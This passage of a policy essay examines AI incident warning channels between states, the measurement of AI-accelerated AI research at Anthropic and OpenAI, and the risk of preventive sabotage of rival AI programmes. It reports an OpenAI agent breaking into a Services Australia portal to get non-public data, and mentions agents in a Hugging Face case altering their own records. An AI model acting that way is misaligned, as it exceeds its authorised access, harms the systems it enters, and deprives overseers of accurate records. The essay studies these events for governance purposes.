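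Swedish scientists could work out what had happened at Chernobyl from the fallout, without trusting anyone in Moscow. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves no comparable evidence, and the agent's operators could miss it far more easily than reactor staff could miss an explosion.

### The Medicare breach

Australia has the fullest public record of a company warning a foreign government about its agent. On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

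The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

A hearing on the breach took place on 6 October, but much of the detail emerged on 23 November, when the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In Australian dates, the time went as follows:

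| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Its staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
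| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 4 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The Prime Minister's office therefore heard after 92 days, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of them. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the company's delay at 84 days because it starts from the American date.)

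An incident channel could not have helped during the first 54 days, because nobody knew there was a breach to report. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of old agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Australia's systems also missed the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

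The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse, since OpenAI's security team had already written up the incident. A legal reporting deadline would have helped most during this period. Checking the facts takes time, but the company could have sent a short notice first and the details later, as states must under the 1986 convention.

OpenAI sent its notice of the breach at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then rated the breach as low in impact and reported it up through the agency and the minister's office. The AI Safety Institute contacted the agency only on 19 September, the day a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had involved the institute. The sender of a warning about an incident that might be an act of war would need an address that reaches people with authority to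 act, and the receiving government would need a rule for who is told next.

Officials also worried about publicity. News reports had described OpenAI's plan to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve. Garrett McDonald, the agency's information security chief, wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing about this incident without mutual agreement. Rival governments would have to agree on rules for publicity beforehand. A government that receives a confidential warning and then reads about it in the press may not keep the next one confidential, and a government that fears embarrassment may not send a warning.

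Australia is an American ally and the breach did little harm, so Australian officials did not have to decide whether the United States had attacked them. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, Chinese officials could have found the breach during 83 days without any warning and decided for themselves whether it was an American attack.

### Proving that nobody ordered the intrusion

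Much of a warning's value depends on whether it comes before the victim finds the intruder. Suppose a government would otherwise think an intrusion equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. Suppose also that after a real accident there is a 60% chance that the other side notices in time and warns first, while only 5% of attackers would do so, because a warning would expose their operation. An early warning then lowers the government's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 50% to about 8%.

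If no warning comes and the victim discovers the intruder itself, its estimate that the intrusion was deliberate rises to about 70%. The other government will probably then call it an accident, whether or not it was. If 95% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would do so, the explanation lowers the estimate only to 67%. (All these figures are invented.) An innocent government whose developers are slow to notice an escape therefore looks like a guilty one. In the Medicare case, most of the delay was in noticing.

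After that, the sender needs evidence that an attacker would be unwilling or unable to supply. The best candidate is information that helps the recipient end the intrusion, such as the flaw the agent used, the addresses it came from and the passwords it took. A spy who wanted to keep access would lose it by sharing this information. OpenAI provided some of it in its email to Services Australia, explaining that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The company also offered supporting evidence and a briefing.

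The victim can also check a specific account. Services Australia searched its own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out of its notice. If the logs match the notice, the victim has some reason to believe the rest of the account, but the warning has made matters worse if the victim finds more than the sender admitted. This check is a better test than relying on the sender's records alone, because a state could forge its records, and METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had altered some of theirs.

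The agent's instructions and behaviour can also help show that an intrusion was accidental. If an agent was told to research medical spending and took aggregate statistics, the intrusion does not look much like espionage. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had established ongoing access, which an intelligence service would usually want. But this evidence is weaker if the attacker is careful, because they could give an agent an innocent task that happened to lead through a rival's network. The evidence is also hard to share, because a rival could learn what the model is capable of from a full record of what the agent did. Triolo thinks an incident channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

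### The American–Chinese incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to build such a channel. On 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Five days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version said "AI" instead of "SI" but was otherwise the same, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

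The two names mean the same thing, but the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, while Beijing's text kept the old one. Any joint definition therefore needs to state that they are equivalent. The larger problem is that the September wording contains no national security test and nothing in its place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

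Whether a breach like the Medicare one would have to be reported depends on the threshold. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, and a breach like Australia's would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Nobody would have had to report the breach under that standard, and probably not under Bessent's national security test either.

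A high threshold keeps trivial incidents out of the channel, but staff might then use it for the first time in a crisis. A low one gives them practice and lets each side learn what an honest report from the other looks like. States could combine the two by having technical staff exchange notices of minor escapes within days and alerting senior officials within hours to anything that touched critical systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

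The choice of officials is also odd for an emergency line. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the AI talks are part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. Both are close to their presidents, which would help in a crisis. But a treasury does not normally investigate network intrusions, so the trade negotiators would have to pass a warning on to the cyber agencies, much as OpenAI's email had to be passed on to reach the right officials in Canberra. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They would need to decide which line to use if an agent entered a military network.

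The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) that Bessent said in his speech of 10 November that the two capitals were still setting up the channel. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said earlier that future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

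Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military decisions, but it did not settle these questions. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the channel as one the two countries had agreed to establish. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* listed the next bilateral session on AI for 27 November. Neither government had publicly shown by then that anyone could send a warning through the channel and get an answer.

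Rival governments could test a warning channel without waiting for an accident. Experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents would show that both sides were serious. To avoid revealing a current weakness, each government could send a notice about an old case as if it had just happened, and the other could record how long the notice took to reach someone able to act.

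### What a warning cannot settle

A state that released an agent on purpose could claim that it escaped, and this alibi becomes more useful as the rival learns to trust such reports. In the earlier example, if 40% of attackers gave an early warning instead of 5%, a warning would lower the estimated chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. A state could also invent an escape to see which networks its rival shuts down in response. Honest mistakes are likely too, especially if governments warn each other before they finish investigating, as they should. A channel therefore needs a way to correct or withdraw a warning without penalty, and recipients should check warnings against their own logs before acting on them.

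A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. Governments sometimes refuse contact to show anger, and they are most likely to be angry when they think they are under attack. Separating technical notices from political calls might help, since an engineer can acknowledge a list of compromised addresses without conceding anything. Analysts in The Straits Times also doubt that the alert system would work well without private companies, which own most of the AI systems likely to escape.

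Even a channel that worked perfectly for reporting AI accidents would not ease a state's fear that its rival will gain a decisive advantage. A state can race ahead on AI while reporting every accident promptly, and it has good reason to report them, because a rival that mistakes an accident for an attack may strike back. An honest warning could even increase the fear. To explain how an AI agent got into a well-defended network, the sender may have to admit that it has a model capable of doing so, which the rival may not have known.

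## Reassuring a rival about sudden gains from automated AI research

A developer can hide its best model from rivals for months by using it only inside the company. One of the model's most valuable uses there is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Each better model speeds up the work on the next one, and this cycle can repeat several times before a foreign government has a product to test. In the extreme case, which developers call recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human help.

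According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. A rival may also worry that using AI to speed up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, long before the process was fully automated. Researchers who still made every decision but worked three times as fast would pull away from their competitors. They could do this with their existing chips and buildings, so satellite images would show nothing new.

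### How a four-month lead becomes sixteen

Suppose one country's best laboratory is four months ahead, so its rival would need four months at the present pace to reach the same point. AI then triples the leader's pace for six months, while the rival keeps its old pace. The leader makes 18 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes 6, so the gap grows from 4 months to 16. In general, if the leader works at m times the old pace for t months, the gap grows by (m − 1) × t months.

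| Leader's pace (old pace = 1) | Gap after six months | Growth in the gap over one month | Over three months | Over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.8 months | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 months | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 months | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 28 months | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Regular reports to the rival would limit how far the gap could grow before the rival heard about it, though they would not slow the leader down. With quarterly reports, the rival's estimate of the leader's progress would be off by at most about one month of work at the old pace if the leader worked 1.3 times as fast, and by at most six months if it worked three times as fast. If each report also took a month to prepare, the error at triple pace could reach eight months.

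Without reports, a rival would have to judge the leader's progress by the products on sale, which could mislead it. Suppose the leader released its best model on the first day and nothing more for six months, and the rival passed that model after four months. At the end of the six months, the rival would seem to be two months ahead but would actually be 16 months behind, and the leader's next release would reveal 18 months of progress at once. A government that expects such a shock has a reason to consider a preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

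Real cases would be more complicated. If the rival's own research doubled in pace, the gap would reach 10 months instead of 16. If the cycle strengthened, so that the leader worked at twice the old pace for three months and four times the old pace for the next three, the gap would still end at 16 months. But a report halfway through would have shown a gap of 7 months, and a rival that assumed steady growth would have expected it to end at 10.

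The rival might also catch up by theft. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher and train its own within a few months, according to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI. A leading state that believes this will guard its laboratory more closely and be less willing to let anyone in to check its progress.

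### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure how much of the work of building its Claude models is done by Claude itself. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no human involved). At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none reached level 5.

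Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, as Globaia notes. The ratings are therefore not arbitrary, but a foreign government would still see a company using its own product to grade itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that developers have no standard method for such measurements, so a 26% figure from another company might not be comparable.

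The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where people reviewing code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, which is weak evidence of how much they achieved. Over the previous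 six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI relied on another AI system to judge success. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more computing power to run them on.

Neither company's figures show directly how much faster research is going, and other estimates vary widely. METR (2026), the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, surveyed technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt answers that high. Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that its researchers' output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Before METR's latest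 inquiry, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is a report that METR published on 5 November, after working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the example above, the gap across that range would be between 5.8 and 16 months.

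METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, and found that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom worked alone.

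Outsiders had seen less of this. Anthropic's published estimates were at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it counted newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A foreign government that relied on the company's products and public documents would have made the same mistake as the rival in the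 example, though a smaller one.

The risk documents had the same kind of gap earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk argument overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to METR's November account, that speedup did occur.

METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the gains on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4. In informal polls, staff put their productivity with the newest model at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful,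 so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The inquiry covered only one American company, so it doesn't show how fast any Chinese developer is moving.

### Whether the cycle can sustain itself

A research programme can double its pace once and stay there, or each gain can make the next one come faster. Only the second would keep widening the gap at a growing rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. (Cunningham is also one of the people who wrote METR's November report.) They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that gets faster even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the simplified version that they fit to data, this happens when

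return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. They set the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

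Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the return on each point to be rising.

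Even if the October staff polls are accurate, they don't establish whether the gain per point is past the threshold. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would be about 17% per point, which is past it. But the newest internal model was presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8, and if it was 25 points above the 2025 model, the same gain would be about 10% per point.

There are also reasons to expect the cycle to weaken. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, some new algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, and the easiest improvements may run out. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration might be confined to work that is easy to verify, such as mathematics and software. That limit may not reassure a rival's defence ministry much, since software includes the tools for attacking networks.

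### What a leader could disclose, and what it would give away

| Disclosure | What it would tell the rival | Who could check it | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | How far automation has gone | Evaluators with access to work records and staff | Which parts of research AI now does well |
| Computing power used by AI researchers | How much effort the leader puts into automated research | Auditors with data-centre usage logs | The scale of the programme and perhaps its location |
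| Gap between the best internal model and the best released one | How much progress outsiders cannot see | Evaluators who run the same tests on both | That a stronger model exists and is worth stealing |
| Agreed points at which to stop and consult | When the leader will talk before going further | Evaluators for the measurements; the rival can see whether the leader calls | The timing of important advances |

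The share of research done by AI is already public for one company, but it is the least useful of the four because it depends on how the developer divides up its tasks and may have little to do with the pace of progress. Two governments could make it more comparable by agreeing on one task list and letting outside staff re-rate a random sample.

Computing power is a better early sign. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. But outsiders cannot see what a chip is running, so an auditor would need the operator's logs, and the operator would have to label its workloads honestly.

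A disclosure about one model would also be misleading. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because its hacking skills might be dangerous. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. A rival that monitored only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, although the total hardly changed. A rival needs a figure for all research computing, broken down by purpose.

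For a rival worried about a hidden lead, the score of the best internal model matters most. A score shows how far a developer has got but not how it got there, so it reveals less than an inspection of the research would. Anthropic did roughly this in November, when it let METR publish the rate of improvement but redacted most of what explained it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the causes were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster.

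To make such scores credible abroad, the two governments could agree on a set of tests and have evaluators they both accept run them on each side's best internal model. A developer might still hold back a stronger model, so the evaluators would also need a list of completed training runs to compare with the computing logs. This would be intrusive, but less so than handing over the algorithms.

Agreed stopping points can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that the company had crossed it, thezvi reports, while McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If people disagree this much about one company's policy, two rival governments would probably disagree more. A rule that triggered talks when the pace had doubled would be especially hard to apply,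 since METR's range runs from well below double to well above it.

Governments could more easily agree on events that clearly either happened or didn't, such as the first time any kind of research task runs without human involvement. They could also set a lower threshold for consulting than for stopping, so that a false alarm would lead only to a meeting. The measurements would have to be quick. METR took 85 days from start to publication, and in that time a leader moving at double the old pace would have extended its lead over its rival by nearly three months. Developers would therefore need to report their own rough figures every month, and slower outside inquiries would be needed to catch false reports.

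A leader also gives up more by keeping a promise to stop as the research cycle speeds up. If research is moving three times as fast as before, stopping for a month means losing what used to be three months of progress. A rival would be right to wonder whether a leader that made the promise at normal speed would still keep it at the faster pace.

### The calls to slow down and the replies

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers in several countries should be able to slow or pause frontier work together, and that each should be able to verify that the others had done so. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead. More than 1,350 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, they wanted an international effort to build the technical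 and political tools for managing the speed of development. This is a more modest request than a pause, and it fits the evidence, because most of the measurements needed to verify a slowdown are still prototypes.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown to give safety work time to catch up, and for government regulation. Anthropic also committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

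President Trump rejected new rules, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Other executives mostly preferred to leave the decision to the industry. Altman and Huang argued that companies would pace the technology safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

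Beijing rejected the executives' appeal, but it warned about recursive self-improvement in its own safety framework, so it might be more likely to accept a proposal limited to automated research than a general slowdown.

METR's report has made the American position less persuasive. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old pace while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that wanted its competitors to stop while it pressed ahead could have published the same essay. Anthropic can answer that it never promised to slow down alone. It also invited METR in and let METR publish an embarrassing figure, which a company with something to hide would have been less willing to do. Chinese officials could still conclude that Anthropic wants only its competitors to slow down.

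Sceptics of an intelligence explosion think the fear is exaggerated. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) at 8%. These forecasts predate the 2026 figures.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's six forecasters now expect an AI researcher better than any human to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though they call their analysis highly preliminary. The publication Scheme replies that METR's data fit a one-time jump just as well as a self-reinforcing cycle.

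Regular reports of internal models' scores would help a rival tell which explanation of the jump is right. Anthropic's scores are currently rising by about 7 points a quarter. If one unusually large training run caused most of the jump, and the real speed-up is the 1.2 to 1.5 times that Scheme describes as possible, the gains should fall back to around 5 points. If automated research is accelerating itself as strongly as the AI Futures model predicts for 2027, they should average 15 or more. A government could see a difference that large within a few reports, even with noisy tests, provided that the leader kept reporting once the scores became alarming.

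## Removing the motive to sabotage a rival's AI programme

A government could learn from accurate reports about a rival's strongest models that it will soon be far behind, and conclude that it should attack the rival's AI programme while it still can. It might decide this even if it believes the rival has no hostile plans today, because in two years the rival will be much stronger and its plans could have changed.

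### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this the commitment problem: a state that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now not to exploit that strength. James Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why sensible governments fail to reach it. One of his answers was that each side hides its real strength and resolve to get better terms. Notices, inspections and hotlines can help with that. Another was the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if neither side is hiding anything. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it explains several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately, all of which involve a large, rapid shift in power.

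Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states share benefits worth 10 now and 100 in the future, and one of them is falling behind in AI. If they fight, the winner takes everything still to be shared, and each side loses 15 in the process. The state falling behind has a 0.5 probability of winning a fight today, which drops to 0.2 once its rival has the better AI.

If the weaker state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 110 − 15 = 40. If it waits, the rival can give it at most the full 10 today. Later, the rival has to offer only what the weaker state could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5. Waiting is worth at most 10 + 5 = 15, so the weaker state attacks.

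This leaves both sides worse off. The rival also expects 40 from a war today, so an even split of the 110 would give each side 15 more than fighting would. The rival would therefore promise that split. But even if it gave up all 10 of the initial benefits, it would still owe 45 of the 100 that come later and keep only 55. By then it could expect 65 from a war (0.8 × 100 − 15), so it would rather fight than keep its word. The weaker state can foresee this, so it does not believe the promise.

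The example assumes that the stronger state will bargain as hard as it can. A more generous state might give up as much as 35 later to avoid a war, which would make waiting worth 45, but a frightened government is unlikely to count on that.

The decision depends on four numbers. The table shows how much each would have to change, with the other three held fixed, for waiting to be as good as attacking.

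| What the weaker state considers | In the example | Level at which waiting is as good |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning a fight later | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Its chance of success if it attacks now | 0.5 | About 0.27 |
| The cost of attacking now | 15 | 40 |
| What the stronger rival will leave it later | 5 | 30 |

All four changes would prevent the attack, but they leave the weaker state in very different positions. If its later chance stays at 0.45, it can expect 40 without fighting. If the rival's defences cut the weaker state's present chance to 0.27, it stays at peace because it has no better option, but it can still expect only 15 and is as afraid as before.

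### When leaders are likeliest to attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller counts laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power stations among the possible targets of a preventive attack, along with the models themselves, researchers and investors. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination or threats, so the attack need not look like a war. States have considered or used nearly all of these methods against other countries' nuclear programmes.

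Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, offer a framework for judging when a state would attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the various forms of preventive attack would work;
- what each would cost;
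- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

These correspond closely to the four numbers in the example. Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

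A state that already has AGI can also be tempted to attack, though a desperate state that is losing the race is the more obvious attacker. The leader is at the height of its power and expects to lose ground as others catch up. Suppose it would win a fight with a probability of 0.8 now and 0.5 after its rival catches up. Attacking is then worth 73 and waiting at most 45. The difference of 28 is slightly larger than the 25 that tempted the weaker state, and the leader's AI might also let it attack with fewer resources or make the attack harder to trace.

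Washington and Beijing therefore have to reassure each other. Most proposals are about how the leader can calm the country behind it. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country behind also needs evidence that the leader will not strike to stay ahead, and the leader needs some reason to think it could tolerate losing its monopoly.

According to a passage Clark quotes from the paper, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind can expect time to catch up. Clark infers that explaining to governments how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, which is awkward for those who advise them.

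Mueller advises leading states not to oversell what AGI could do for their armed forces. Governments still have to describe dangerous abilities to discuss how to control them, but they can do so without boasting about dominance, which gives a rival no useful information about safety.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the motive for attack instead of removing it. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the system would endanger other states whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They therefore expect states to spy on each other's most dangerous projects and sabotage them if necessary. They think that if every state expects this, none will try to dominate the others. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's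 mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between AI powers.

A state could disrupt a rival's project in steps of increasing severity:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, buildings and internal messages.
2. It secretly degrades a training run or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks the same sites physically.
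5. It widens the conflict, for instance by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. They also doubt that a state could protect a project well enough to escape the threat. No current defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still bribe an employee or interfere during construction.

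Several of MAIM's measures would count as confidence-building in any other setting. Each side would explain its escalation steps in advance so that the other did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would show which sites merely served ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a prohibited model, though they call this speculative.

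In the example, MAIM would keep the weaker state's present chance of success high and rely on the leader to hold back in response, so that little of the shift in power would happen. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China threatened American projects while building its own, the United States could either keep racing and risk strikes or negotiate a slower pace for both countries. MAIM therefore works only if American leaders prefer a slower pace to a war.

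The motive for sabotage also depends on Chinese leaders being very frightened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists as a premise that they expect sole American possession of superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's time as a great power. It adds that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not by itself bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap. If that is right, a smaller gap would weaken the motive for sabotage without any threat.

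### RAND's objections and the reply

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Restating their case in February 2026, Mazarr argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Its intelligence about the other's progress would also not be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Both governments would watch each other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, in what the RAND researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

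They also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or carries on and suffers sabotage, but carrying on gives it some chance of success.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it kept hardening its sites while refusing talks and inspections, other governments would learn that it was hostile and could justify stronger action. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence depend on what comes after sabotage. If losing the project would not deter the rival, the rival has to fear something worse, which brings back the danger of a wider war.

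Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals should regard it as grounds for sabotage if AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. They add that such a red line need not be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line lies.

The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas AI takes over research gradually and out of public view. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast without full autonomy. A rival that waited for full autonomy could fall far behind before anyone reached it. If it chose an earlier threshold, it might have to threaten ordinary work that its own laboratories also do.

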